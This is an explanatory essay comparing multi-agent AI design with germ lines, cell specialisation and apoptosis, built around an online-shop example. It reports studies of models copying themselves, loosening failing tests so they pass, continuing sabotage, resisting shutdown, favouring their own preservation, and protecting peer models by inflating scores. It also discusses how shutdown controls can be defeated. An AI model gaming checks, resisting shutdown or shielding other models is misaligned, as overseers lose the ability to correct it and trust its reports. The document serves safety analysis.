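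The evidence is mixed on whether models that can copy themselves will do so unprompted. UK AISI had found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously, but Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cite experiments in which models copied themselves without explicit prompting. These findings are easier to reconcile if copying is sometimes just a convenient way to finish a task. In one scenario in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, agents have to keep a service running while an automatic process keeps scaling it down, and adding a replica is an obvious solution. A subagent told to keep the shop's checkout available could face the same choice.

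For a closed model, the developer can enforce part of the copying rule by preventing access to the weights. But a subagent with access to the shop's account could start a new instance through the developer's service and leave it running. The shop's owner would therefore also have to restrict subagents' access to the account.

### How a habit can outlive its job

A developer can enforce the weights rule in its literal sense by giving subagents no access to the weights and running no training during a job. Habits can still pass from one agent to another. Suppose the shop's test subagent finds that a check on old orders keeps failing. It completes its brief by loosening the check until it passes.

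If the subagent has a saved memory, it may write down that the old-order check is unreliable and should be loosened. The test subagent on the next job reads the note and loosens the check, though its weights have not changed. The habit stays within one shop and ends if someone notices the note and deletes it.

The habit also spreads through shared files and prompts. The orchestrator might copy the advice into the instructions that all five subagents read, and the security subagent could then treat its own failing checks as unreliable. If the owner's web agency uses those instructions as a template for other clients, the habit spreads to shops where the original check never existed. The loosened test also stays in the shop's code, where later agents may take it as an example of how the shop writes tests.

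The habit can reach the weights if a developer collects records of successful jobs as training data. All the tests passed, so an automatic filter would keep this record. Hintze's experiments give some idea of how well such traits survive. He trained a new copy of a small language model from scratch on text that its parent had generated. After two billion tokens, the copy recovered only about a third of the parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. But it learned to reproduce almost perfectly one short program that was repeated throughout the training. It also agreed with its parent most on the kind of text the parent usually writes. A habit that appears in thousands of job records may therefore be passed on more reliably than rare knowledge, although Hintze did not test such habits.

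Code written for the training process is the most indirect route and may have the widest effect. Suppose an AI company uses the same model to write the checks that decide when a new model earns a reward for solving a programming problem. If the first model loosens a check, training will reward solutions that do not work. The new model can then learn to produce faulty solutions even if all the shop's records are removed from its training data.

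### The barrier at an AI laboratory

By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The figure counts lines of code accepted for production, and Anthropic considers it conservative because its records miss some of Claude's work. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more if scripts and experimental code are included. In January, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company-wide figure was between 70% and 90%, and that Claude Code had written about 90% of its own code. Agents at Anthropic are therefore already writing much of the software that later agents run in.

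The 80% figure covers the whole codebase. Anthropic does not say how much of the code that trains its models comes from Claude, but Claude does work on the training systems. When an upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers, and it found the responsible setting and confirmed a fix in about two hours. A repair like this doesn't necessarily affect what a model learns, but other changes to the same systems could.

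People at Anthropic still choose the goals, and code changes no weights until someone runs it. The remaining barrier is therefore mostly review. An automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge. Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, all of which its engineers had missed. Copies of a model often share blind spots, so Claude may miss bugs in code that Claude wrote. Human review would be more independent, but it is already a bottleneck.

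Models might also do damage deliberately. UK AISI tested models acting as research agents inside an AI company. When a sabotage attempt was already under way, Claude Mythos Preview continued it in 7% of cases and Opus 4.7 in none. AISI advises caution about these results because models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. Anthropic warns that rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors.

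By the strict definition, then, Anthropic has no segregated germ line. A plant's functional germ line, which works by keeping risky events rare, may be a more realistic model for a laboratory than the early separation in animals. A laboratory could identify the small part of its code that shapes what models learn, such as reward checks and data filters, and keep AI-written changes there few enough for people to examine each one. Claude could keep writing most of the remaining code. The two parts are hard to separate, however, because a fault in an ordinary shared library can also affect the code that calculates rewards.

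### What agents lose if they cannot pass on what they learn

A strict barrier prevents subagents from passing on useful lessons. Suppose the migration subagent discovers that some of the shop's oldest addresses have no postcode. If it may not record this, the next migration subagent has to discover it again, perhaps after losing some orders. The same waste occurs across thousands of customers if the developer learns nothing from their jobs.

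Developers can also improve an agent without changing its weights. One way is to improve its scaffold, the outside software that gives a model tools and breaks up its tasks. UK AISI compared models in a minimal set-up with models in the best available scaffolds, and found that scaffolds raised the average success rate on a standard programming test by almost 40% in late 2024, although the gap has since narrowed. Notes and instructions can also hold much of what an agent learns, and people can read, correct and delete them. An owner might accept the migration subagent's note about postcodes and reject the test subagent's advice to loosen checks. Reviewing notes takes time, though, and the owner may not know enough about code to tell good advice from bad.

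Developers can also learn from deployment without training on everything an agent did. Selection among animals works similarly, because how well the whole body survives affects which germ lines continue. A developer could record whether customers could place orders a month after a job and use that to choose between ways of training the next model. The loosened check would count against the training method that produced it if it let a fault through. But one result per job contains much less information than a full record of every step, so later models would improve more slowly.

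Agents would probably adapt fastest if they broke both rules by copying their weights and training the copies on what they had learned. Hintze calls this "Lamarckian self-modification" but did not test it. Such a lineage could pass on the missing postcodes and the loosened check equally quickly, without a person having to approve either.

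## Terminal differentiation and narrow specialist subagents

A body limits which cells can pass on their genes by separating the germ line from the soma, and it also limits what each cell can do while alive. A nerve cell does not contract like muscle or make digestive enzymes, and most nerve cells never divide again. Engineers divide work among specialist subagents in a similar way, and one argument in AI safety is that a system of narrow parts is safer than a single agent that can do everything. The strength of that argument depends on how narrow the parts are and on what they can do together.

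### How a cell commits to one job

Almost all the cells in a body have the same genes, so a nerve cell differs from a muscle cell mainly in which genes are active. Signals from neighbouring cells activate transcription factors, proteins that attach to DNA and turn other genes on or off. Some of those genes encode further transcription factors, so one signal can change the activity of hundreds of genes. These changes can outlast the signal because some transcription factors keep their own genes switched on.

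The cell also repacks its DNA. DNA winds around proteins to form chromatin, and a cell cannot easily use the genes in tightly packed stretches. Ma and Buttitta (2017) note in *Chromatin organization changes during the establishment and maintenance of the postmitotic state* that chromatin moves less and its tightly packed regions cluster together as cells lose developmental options.

The guard cells that open and close the pores in a leaf show how these steps fit together. A transcription factor called FAMA helps turn a young cell into a guard cell. FAMA and a partner protein then recruit enzymes that put a silencing mark on genes that the plant's stem cells need. Other proteins keep the chromatin around FAMA's own gene open. *Molecular mechanisms underlying the maintenance of terminal differentiation in Arabidopsis guard cells* describes these as active processes that continue throughout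 the cell's life.

Many specialized cells also leave the cell cycle, the sequence of growth and DNA copying that ends in division. Ma, McKay and Buttitta (2019), in *Changes in chromatin accessibility ensure robust cell cycle exit*, studied this exit in the fruit fly wing. A group of proteins called DREAM usually starts the exit by repressing genes needed for division. Cells can stay out of the cycle even when DREAM is impaired, and the researchers found evidence of a backup in which chromatin closes at a few critical cell-cycle genes.

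Most differentiated cells still have the genes they don't use, and biologists can reactivate them. In the 1960s, John Gurdon moved nuclei from the gut cells of tadpoles into frog eggs without working nuclei of their own, and a few of the eggs grew into adult frogs. In 2006, Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka added four transcription factors to mouse skin cells and obtained cells much like embryonic stem cells, though only a tiny fraction of the cells converted. Mature mammalian red blood cells can't be reprogrammed in these ways because they have expelled their nuclei.

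Tumour cells often lose their specialization too, which could be a cause of the tumour or a consequence of its growth. In one form of leukaemia, the loss is clearly part of the cause, since doctors can treat the disease with a relative of vitamin A that makes the immature cells finish maturing.

### Four ways to make an agent narrow

An engineer can specialize an agent by changing its instructions, permissions or weights, or by using a different model. The table lists these methods roughly in order of how much ability they remove.

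| Method | What the agent can still do | What reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| A role written in the prompt | Everything the model could do before | Another instruction |
| Restricted tools and permissions | Plan anything, but act only through the remaining tools | A change of settings, or a flaw in them |
| Fine-tuning | Much of what the original model could do, sometimes less well | Further training, and sometimes a clever prompt |
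| A small model trained for one task | Little besides the task | Training another model |

Even if the online shop's orchestrator tells the documentation subagent that it is a technical writer, the subagent can still write database code, and a malicious instruction hidden in a help page might get it to do so. The role prompt is like a signal that reaches a cell but leaves its chromatin unchanged.

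Permissions are firmer because software outside the model enforces them. The documentation subagent can read and search the shop's files, but any attempt to edit one will fail, whatever its context contains. It can still recommend a harmful edit in its report to the orchestrator, which may have permission to make it.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on examples of one kind of task. It changes the weights, so the specialization no longer depends on a prompt. A small model trained from the start for a single task comes closest to a differentiated cell. Suppose the shop uses one that only reports whether a line of text contains a postal address. No instruction could make it write code or plans. Like a red blood cell and unlike a nerve cell, it has no unused abilities that someone could reactivate.

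The order of the middle two is debatable, because a permission can rule out an action completely, whereas fine-tuning may only make it less likely. Fine-tuning can also have effects well outside the intended task. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the original model gave no harmful or hostile answers, but the fine-tuned model gave them about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans.

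The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. The assistant's code still had flaws, but the assistant was no longer deceiving anyone, which suggests that the original examples had taught the model something about the assistant's character as well as about code. A cell can close particular genes and leave the others alone, whereas fine-tuning adjusts weights that a model uses for many purposes. The examples in this experiment were deliberately bad, and most narrow training probably has milder side effects. Still, a developer who fine-tunes a test-writing specialist should check how it behaves when it isn't writing tests.

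### Comprehensive AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) made the fullest early case for building advanced AI from task-focused parts. He proposed that advanced abilities could come from a large collection of services, each with a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a component. Most earlier discussions had imagined the same abilities in a single agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals in the world. Some services would develop new ones, which would make the collection comprehensive. The services might also produce agents, but no single agent would have to run everything.

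Drexler drew partly on the modern organization. People learn organic chemistry, financial management and customer relations separately because these subjects have little to do with one another, and a company that needs all three would gain little by merging the jobs. He also described a translation system in which a managing component sent fragments of sentences to a few of several thousand small networks. The networks all had the same design but specialized in different aspects of language during training.

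The main safety appeal of a specialist subagent is that engineers can test it by itself and reuse the version that works. They can limit the information it receives, or restart it from a saved state so that it retains nothing from its last job. Independent systems can also compete to propose solutions while others search for flaws. The same ability is harder to test in an agent with larger goals, because that agent may have a reason to deceive the testers.

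Drexler did not claim that this would make AI safe. Services that can develop other services could also build a dangerous agent, and he saw no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents. He warned that interconnected services might begin to act like an agent that nobody had designed.

In 2019, Drexler wrote that for AI systems "Generality is a challenge, not a default". Large language models have reversed this. They acquire broad abilities first, and developers narrow them afterwards. The online shop's agents have the structure that Drexler recommended, with separate tasks and a coordinator, but any of the five subagents could do most of the others' work. They also have little of the independence that his competing checks require, because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. Drexler also kept AI products separate from the systems that develop them, but Claude now writes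 much of the code at the company that develops it.

### Whether narrow parts make a safe whole

The simplest form of the safety argument is that a system of narrow parts is safer than a capable agent because a narrow part cannot form a broad plan. The model that detects addresses indeed cannot, but a general model with a job title in its prompt still can. Most current agent systems are built from general models of this kind, so the argument fails for them.

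A system made only of narrow parts can still have general abilities. A brain can plan a journey, even though none of its nerve cells can. Drexler's proposal depends on this, because his services are supposed to do together whatever a single general agent could do.

However, competence at the steps of a task does not reliably add up to success at the whole, according to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on the failures of language-model agents. An agent may satisfy each requirement of a travel plan separately and still fail to produce a plan that satisfies them all. This unreliability offers some protection against dangerous plans that need many coordinated steps, but the protection is weak because engineers are trying to make the systems more reliable.

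A stronger reply from defenders of narrow subagents is that people can inspect what passes between them. If the shop's subagents communicate only with the orchestrator, a job may involve just five briefs and five reports. The owner can record these messages, block one, or replace a subagent and see what changes. When a single model does the whole job, some of the corresponding steps happen inside the network, where they are hard to read. Drexler makes the related point that black boxes contain much the same division of labour but hide it.

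A connection between parts of a system is useful for inspection only if the inspector can understand what passes through it. Neuroscientists, for example, cannot read a travel plan from the signals between two nerve cells. Subagents have an advantage here because they usually exchange ordinary language, but a readable message can still omit what matters. A subagent that runs tests can truthfully report that every test passed without mentioning that the tests are weak. A harmful plan might also be divided so that every message looks innocent, a problem that firms have too.

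The number of connections between agents also matters. If *n* agents can all message one another, there are *n*(*n* − 1) one-way channels, which is 20 for five agents and 9,900 for a hundred. If a hundred subagents communicate only through an orchestrator, they need 200 channels, one in each direction for each subagent. But the orchestrator then has to understand the whole job, so the system still contains a generalist. Restricting the subagents does little to stop a harmful plan that starts with the orchestrator, so the owner should check the orchestrator's briefs and decisions first.

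Some measurements suggest that checking agents' results before combining them helps. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently without such checks, and still grew 4.4-fold with a central coordinator. These errors were ordinary mistakes rather than attempts to evade a check.

### Specialist teams and single agents at equal compute

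If specialist teams performed much better than single agents, developers would have a practical reason to use them regardless of their effect on safety. Comparing the two fairly is difficult because a team usually does more computation, as Anthropic's research system did.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave teams and single agents the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model generates while working towards an answer. Each question required combining several facts. One team split its budget equally among four agents: two solvers, a fact extractor, and a sceptic that looked for pitfalls. Another step then combined their work. The table gives average accuracy over four models and two sets of questions.

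| Thinking-token limit | Single agent | Team with specialist roles |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.3% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 36.5% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.1% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 39.8% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 41.7% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% |

The team led only when the limit was 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning in either arrangement. The single agent's lead was largest at a limit of 1,000 tokens and had almost vanished by 10,000. The single agents generally used less of their allowance.

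Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with a result from information theory. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything in the single agent's context, and *M* the messages that a team derives from *C*. Then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A message can lose the decisive fact but cannot contain more information about the answer than the context it came from. The inequality guarantees an advantage only to an agent that uses its context perfectly, and real models do not.

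To test this limit, Tran and Kiela corrupted the context and compared one agent with a team that worked through the question in sequence. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still did better. At 70%, the team did clearly better. When they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the team never outperformed the single agent. Separate steps may therefore help an agent recover information from badly damaged text, but having many documents is not by itself a reason to use a team.

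Results vary more on tasks that involve tools. Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team on six such tasks, using the same tools, prompts and computing budgets. On financial analysis, which divides easily into separate questions, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than the single agent. (These are relative changes, so a score of 30% would rise to about 54%.) On web browsing, a team whose agents exchanged messages directly scored 9.2% higher. On a planning game where each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than the single agent. Adding agents also tended to reduce performance on tasks where a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The study mainly varied how agents coordinate, so it cannot separate the effect of specialized roles from the effect of dividing the work.

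A wider audit suggests that many reported gains come from giving the team more attempts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, examined nine studies of multi-agent systems, including debates and teams with different roles. Teams beat a single attempt by one agent in 123 comparisons, but 53 of those wins disappeared when the agent could make several attempts and combine them. Against that kind of baseline, or one with a matched budget, the teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average. In one of the nine studies, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a simple vote among the five agents' answers before the debate 74.7%.

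*PACE* also proves that messages cannot add information about the answer if every agent starts with the same evidence. Specialists with different evidence can learn from one another. Suppose three subagents each hold a random bit, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1. Finding the answer takes all three bits, because any one or two reveal nothing about it. But agents still have to share and combine what they know. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided the evidence for a four-choice question among agents and let them debate, the agents did worse than random guessing.

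In the online shop, a single agent could write both the migration and the checkout code, keeping the database field's name in its context throughout. There is more reason to keep the security subagent separate, particularly if it can read server logs that the programmer never sees. Its read-only permission would also prevent it from breaking the code it reviews, which is useful even if the team is no more accurate.

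## Apoptosis and subagents that shut themselves down

Restricted permissions limit the damage a faulty subagent can do, but it will keep doing that damage until something stops it. In the body, apoptosis stops many faulty cells. Computer scientists have worked on a software equivalent for more than twenty years, and recent experiments have tested whether language models allow themselves to be shut down. How far engineers should copy the body depends on where the shutdown mechanism is and how much harm a mistaken shutdown would do.

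### What makes a cell take itself apart

Heat, poison or crushing can destroy a cell outright. *Essential versus accessory aspects of cell death* calls this accidental death and contrasts it with regulated death, which the cell's own genetically encoded machinery carries out. Drugs or genetic changes can therefore alter whether and when it happens. Apoptosis is the best-known form of regulated death, and it can start from inside or outside the cell.

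The internal trigger is usually damage. When DNA breaks, a protein called p53 builds up and switches on genes that halt cell division, which allows time for repairs. If the damage is too severe, p53 also switches on genes whose proteins make holes in the outer membrane of the mitochondria. Molecules leak out and activate caspases, enzymes that cut up the cell's proteins. The cell shrinks and breaks into small fragments wrapped in membrane, which other cells eat. Some kinds of internal trouble start this process without p53.

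The external trigger is a death signal, a molecule that another cell releases or displays on its surface. It attaches to a receptor on the target cell. Proteins then gather at the receptor's inner end and activate caspases there, even if the cell is undamaged.

In 1992 the biologist Martin Raff proposed that most animal cells always have their death machinery ready and survive only while their neighbours keep sending survival signals. This dependence would keep the numbers of different kinds of cells in balance. In many parts of the developing nervous system, about half the nerve cells die, apparently because their targets supply too little survival signal for all of them. Dependence on neighbours would also eliminate a cell that strays into the wrong tissue, even if no other cell detects it.

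Experiments show the pattern Raff described in many cell types. Koziel, Smigelskaite and colleagues (2013), in *RAF and antioxidants prevent cell death induction after growth factor abrogation*, removed growth factors from two mouse cell lines. This activated BAX, one of the proteins that make holes in mitochondria. A permanently active form of RAF, a protein that normally relays growth signals, kept BAX inactive even without the growth factors. A cell can therefore survive when it should die if something inside it imitates the missing signal.

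Some cells depend less on their neighbours. *Schwann Cell Precursors; Multipotent Glial Cells in Embryonic Nerves* reports that most Schwann cells, which wrap the long fibres of nerve cells, survive without those fibres. In newborn animals, the signalling protein TGFβ actively kills surplus Schwann cells.

Killing by immune cells is a separate process, although the target cell often dies by apoptosis. A killer T cell recognizes viral fragments on an infected cell's surface, then injects enzymes that activate the infected cell's caspases. Because the T cell's receptors trigger the killing, a cell can die this way even if its own damage sensors have failed.

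### From old email to expiring credentials

Network operators once retired a computer and, years later, gave its name to a new one. The new computer then received email up to three years old, which had stayed on the network until the name reappeared. The computer scientist Michael Greenberg and his colleagues worried that software agents might wait as long. An agent with valid credentials could then deliver an upgrade that had been obsolete for years and bring down the network.

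Roy Sterritt of the University of Ulster and Mike Hinchey of NASA proposed apoptosis as a model for such agents in *Apoptosis and Self-Destruct* (2004). *Apoptotic computing* dates the project to 2002 and gives its long-term aim as "Programmed Death by Default for Computer-Based Systems". The project distinguishes a weak form, in which an agent destroys itself when it receives a signal, from a strong form, in which it does so when a "stay alive" signal stops. The strong form is safer if messages can get lost, since an agent that loses contact with its owner will still shut down.

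NASA was then considering swarms of a thousand small spacecraft to explore the asteroids and Saturn's rings. In *Engineering Ultimate Self-Protection in Autonomic Agents for Space Exploration Missions*, Sterritt described self-destruction as the ultimate way for such a system to protect itself. If one craft endangered the mission, the craft in charge would stop sending it a "stay alive" signal, and another would take over its work. However, an enemy could kill healthy agents by blocking their "stay alive" signals. If the system used self-destruct signals instead, an enemy could block those to keep dangerous agents running.

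Engineers now use the same principle. Cloud services issue temporary credentials that expire after minutes or hours. A subagent with an expired credential may keep running, but it can no longer open a database that requires a valid one. Time limits end the run itself, and spending limits end it once the subagent has used a set amount of money or tokens. The closest match to Raff's proposal is a lease, a permission to run that lapses unless another program keeps renewing it.

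Suppose each of the online shop's subagents has a five-minute lease that the orchestrator renews every two minutes. If the orchestrator crashes, every subagent stops within five minutes. A subagent also stops if two renewals in a row are lost. If 1% of renewals are lost at random, an eight-hour job with 240 renewals has about a 2.4% chance of stopping by mistake. A seven-minute lease would cut that to about 0.02%, but a subagent could then run two minutes longer after the orchestrator failed.

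A lease helps only if its renewal shows that someone still wants the work. If an orchestrator renews every lease on a timer, the renewals show only that the orchestrator is running. In the nervous system, the cells that need a nerve send the signals that keep it alive. The shop could imitate this by renewing the migration subagent's lease only while a trial order still goes through on the test copy.

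### Three ways to stop a subagent

An engineer can let the subagent decide whether to shut down, order it to shut down, or have its runtime (the software that runs the model and its tools) end the run without relying on the subagent to comply.

| Design | What ends the run | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary stop | The subagent concludes that it is faulty or no longer needed | Poor judgement, perhaps from the same fault |
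| Stop order | The subagent receives an instruction to stop and complies | A lost message, or a subagent that does not comply |
| Forced stop | The runtime ends the run, whatever the subagent outputs | A flaw in the runtime, or a subagent with access to its controls |

Like a forced stop, apoptosis does not require consent, since caspases cut up a cell's proteins whether or not death benefits the cell. But apoptosis is less dependable, because a cell makes its p53, death receptors and caspases from its own genes, while the machinery for a forced stop is outside the subagent. A mutation in the p53 gene, found in about half of human cancers, removes a trigger for apoptosis after damage. A cell that loses its death receptors no longer responds to death signals.

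Apoptosis therefore resembles a voluntary stop when damage triggers it and a stop order when a signal triggers it, in terms of what can defeat it. The body's nearest equivalent to a forced stop is an interrupted blood supply, which starves cells regardless of their genes. Bodies compensate for the weakness of apoptosis by having several triggers and spare parts. Elephants, for example, have about twenty copies of the gene for p53, most of them altered, which may help explain why they get so little cancer.

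So biology gives engineers little reason to rely on subagents that stop themselves. The case for voluntary stopping is even weaker for AI than for cells, because a mutation disables apoptosis only in one cell and its descendants, while a flaw in a model's judgement affects every instance of that model. Engineers can also put the shutdown machinery out of the subagent's reach, which evolution could not do for cells. A timer in the shop's own files is still within reach if the migration subagent has permission to edit them.

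Researchers have nonetheless looked for ways to make an agent want to accept a stop. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a robot that is unsure how much its planned action is worth to a person. Call the unknown value *U*. Acting at once is worth E(*U*) on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a person who knows *U* allows the action only when *U* is positive, which is worth

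E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

Waiting for the owner's decision is never worse than acting at once if the owner knows the right answer. Suppose the migration subagent believes that a database change has a 90% chance of gaining the owner $100 and a 10% chance of losing $200. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = $70, while waiting for an owner who knows the answer is worth 0.9 × 100 = $90, because the owner would block a change that loses money. But if the owner decides wrongly 30% of the time, waiting is worth only 0.9 × 0.7 × 100 − 0.1 × 0.3 × 200 = $57, and a subagent that cares only about the owner's profit will go ahead without waiting.

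*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes another gap in the argument. An agent that can learn the same thing elsewhere may prefer to disable its switch, find out, and then decide. Adding a reward for stopping creates the opposite problem, and *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) mentions agents that would shut down at the first opportunity. A third approach rewrites the goal so that pursuing it gives the agent no reason to resist shutdown. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) reports that models told to pursue such a goal in a coding test no longer tried to avoid being shut down for cheating. However, a goal stated in a prompt lasts only as long as the model follows the prompt.

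### Whether models accept their own shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research gave models a series of easy math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their computer. Some models, most often OpenAI's o3, interfered with the shutdown and kept working, sometimes even when the instructions told them to allow it.

*Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025) repeated the test at Google DeepMind with different instructions. The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Pro over 1,000 runs of each version.

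| Version | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Instructions do not mention shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions tell the model to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instructions give shutdown priority over the task | 100% |
| Same, and the model learns that a newer one will replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The 7% figure overstates the resistance because it counts even harmless attempts to submit the answers early as non-compliance. With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs. Rajamanoharan and Nanda attribute the behavior to the model's confusion over which of two instructions took priority, and conclude that the test offers little evidence of a drive to survive. Gemini's reasoning often included the possibility that the shutdown was part of the puzzle.

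BlueDot's small replication, *Shutdown resistance revisited*, also found less resistance under clearer instructions. With Palisade's instructions, o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's test, and with the clearer ones it resisted in none of 100. But zero cases in 100 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and zero in 1,000 with a rate of up to about 0.3%. At 0.3%, a company that stops 100,000 subagents would see 300 resist.

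TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* reports that in Palisade's later tests, o3 and Grok 4 still resisted shutdown under instructions meant to remove the ambiguity, and that models resisted more often when told they would never run again. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clarified wording in their own set-up and found it less effective than theirs. That supports their view that wording has a large effect, but it also means that an owner can write a seemingly clear instruction and still get resistance.

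In the comments on their post, one commenter argued that ambiguity is the wrong explanation, and that a model that avoids shutdown to finish its task is doing what theorists of AI risk have long predicted, since staying on helps with almost any goal. Someone defending the post replied that a goal confined to one session is much less dangerous than one a model carries everywhere, because people can tell the model what takes priority. The commenter thought the risk would be nearly the same if the model rediscovered the value of staying on in every new session. Another reader cited an Anthropic experiment in which most models acted to prevent their replacement even when they had no assigned goal and their successor shared the company's priorities. Conflicting instructions cannot easily explain that result, although the models' suspicion that the situation was artificial might.

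*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested for self-preservation without staging a dramatic shutdown. It gave 23 models the test scores of an installed AI system and a slightly better candidate. Each model judged 1,000 such cases twice, once as the installed system and once as the candidate. Thirteen models favoured whichever system they were playing in more than 40% of cases. The rate was 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it usually fell when a model reasoned for longer. The test measures advice rather than behaviour at a shutdown, and a model might favour a system only because it was told to play that role.

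Resistance seems rare in more ordinary situations. Jannes Elstner summarizes a study that gave agents opportunities to scheme for goals such as self-preservation in four realistic settings. They almost never did, though Gemini 3 Pro Preview schemed at a rate of 3% in one setting. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* adds that scenarios with an imminent shutdown can prompt a model to role-play, and that models increasingly recognize such tests.

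*得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (IT之家, October 2026) reports a case from real use. An internal OpenAI model working as a researcher's assistant read that an update would shut down its instance. It considered arranging its own restart but dropped the idea, left handover notes and warned the researcher. OpenAI's Marcus Williams said this was not misalignment, but that a model that prepares for shutdown could make other incidents worse. The owner of a long job would want handover notes. A restart without permission would break the copying rule, because the new instance could outlast the job.

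The word "survival" may mislead. Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite* reports an essay by the psychologist Peter Marshall, who points out that a living rabbit constantly rebuilds itself, replacing even its gut lining every few days. A stopped model doesn't rebuild itself, and it loses only its context, since its weights remain on disk. Comparing it to an animal fleeing a predator does little to explain why some models resist being stopped.

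### Models that protect other models

If an orchestrator decides when its subagents stop, its willingness to stop them matters as much as their willingness to comply. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to evaluate another AI agent or to manage the files that held its weights. Doing this faithfully would lead to the other agent's shutdown. Nobody told the models to prevent the shutdown, but all of them sometimes protected the other agent, at rates of up to 99%. They did so more often if company records described it as a good collaborator.

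*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro prevented its own shutdown in 31% of trials when it knew of a peer and in 1% when it did not. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused openly, calling the shutdown unethical and asking for an appeals process. An open refusal also obstructs the owner, but the owner knows about it.

A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, tested five of the eight models. It confirmed that they protected good collaborators more, but did not confirm the size of the effect. Its figures for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues also got different figures when they ran Gemini 3 Flash again, possibly because Google had changed it.

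The replication also replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The models protected people and AI agents to a similar extent, which is evidence against the idea that they are loyal to other AIs in particular. They may have learned from human writing or safety training not to harm a colleague. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) quotes critics who think the models may have recognized that they were in a simulation, and Potter's reply that her team never claimed the models had a genuine motive to preserve their peers.

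Clear instructions may not help as much here as in the mathematics test. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up from the same group, reports that models resisted against users' requests. Whatever the cause, if an orchestrator inflates a failing subagent's score, the owner has no reason to stop that subagent. The owner can avoid depending on the score by having the runtime enforce time limits and by basing renewals on a trial order rather than on one model's rating of another.

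### The price of a false alarm

A forced stop works on healthy subagents too. Suppose a company runs 100,000 subagents, of which 100 are faulty. A test catches 99% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy ones:

- Faulty subagents stopped: 0.99 × 100 = 99
- Healthy subagents stopped: 0.01 × 99,900 = 999
- Mistaken share of all stops: 999 / (99 + 999) = 91%

The test is accurate, but healthy subagents outnumber faulty ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among the healthy ones causes most of the alarms. If 1,000 subagents were faulty instead, the test would stop 990 faulty subagents and 990 healthy ones, so half the stops would be mistaken.

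Whether 91% is acceptable depends on the cost of stopping a healthy subagent, *c*, and the harm that stopping a faulty one prevents, *H*. Stopping everything the test flags is worthwhile if 99*H* > 999*c*, or when *H* is more than about ten times *c*. If restarting the documentation subagent costs 50 cents, the 999 mistakes cost about $500 in all, and the policy is worthwhile if a faulty subagent would do more than about $5 of damage. If each mistaken stop costs $500 in lost work, that threshold rises to about $5,000.

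Skin cells are like the documentation subagent. Strong sunlight damages their DNA and many of them die, including some that might have recovered, but the skin replaces its outer layer every few weeks anyway. Losing one cell does almost no harm, while keeping a damaged one could lead to a tumour. Heart muscle barely renews itself, so mistaken deaths there cause lasting harm. Software can be designed to make agents easy to replace. The patent *Autonomic and apoptotic, aeronautical and aerospace systems* (Hinchey and Sterritt, 2015) describes a system that automatically creates a replacement whenever an agent destroys itself.

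A second test would remove most of the mistakes if its errors were independent of the first test's. If it were as accurate as the first, it would flag 98 of the 99 faulty subagents again but only 10 of the 999 healthy ones, so about 9% of the stops would be mistaken. Two copies of one model will not have independent errors, because they tend to be wrong about the same cases. The runtime could also suspend a flagged subagent's permissions while a person or another kind of test examines it, much as p53 halts a cell's division before it triggers the cell's death.

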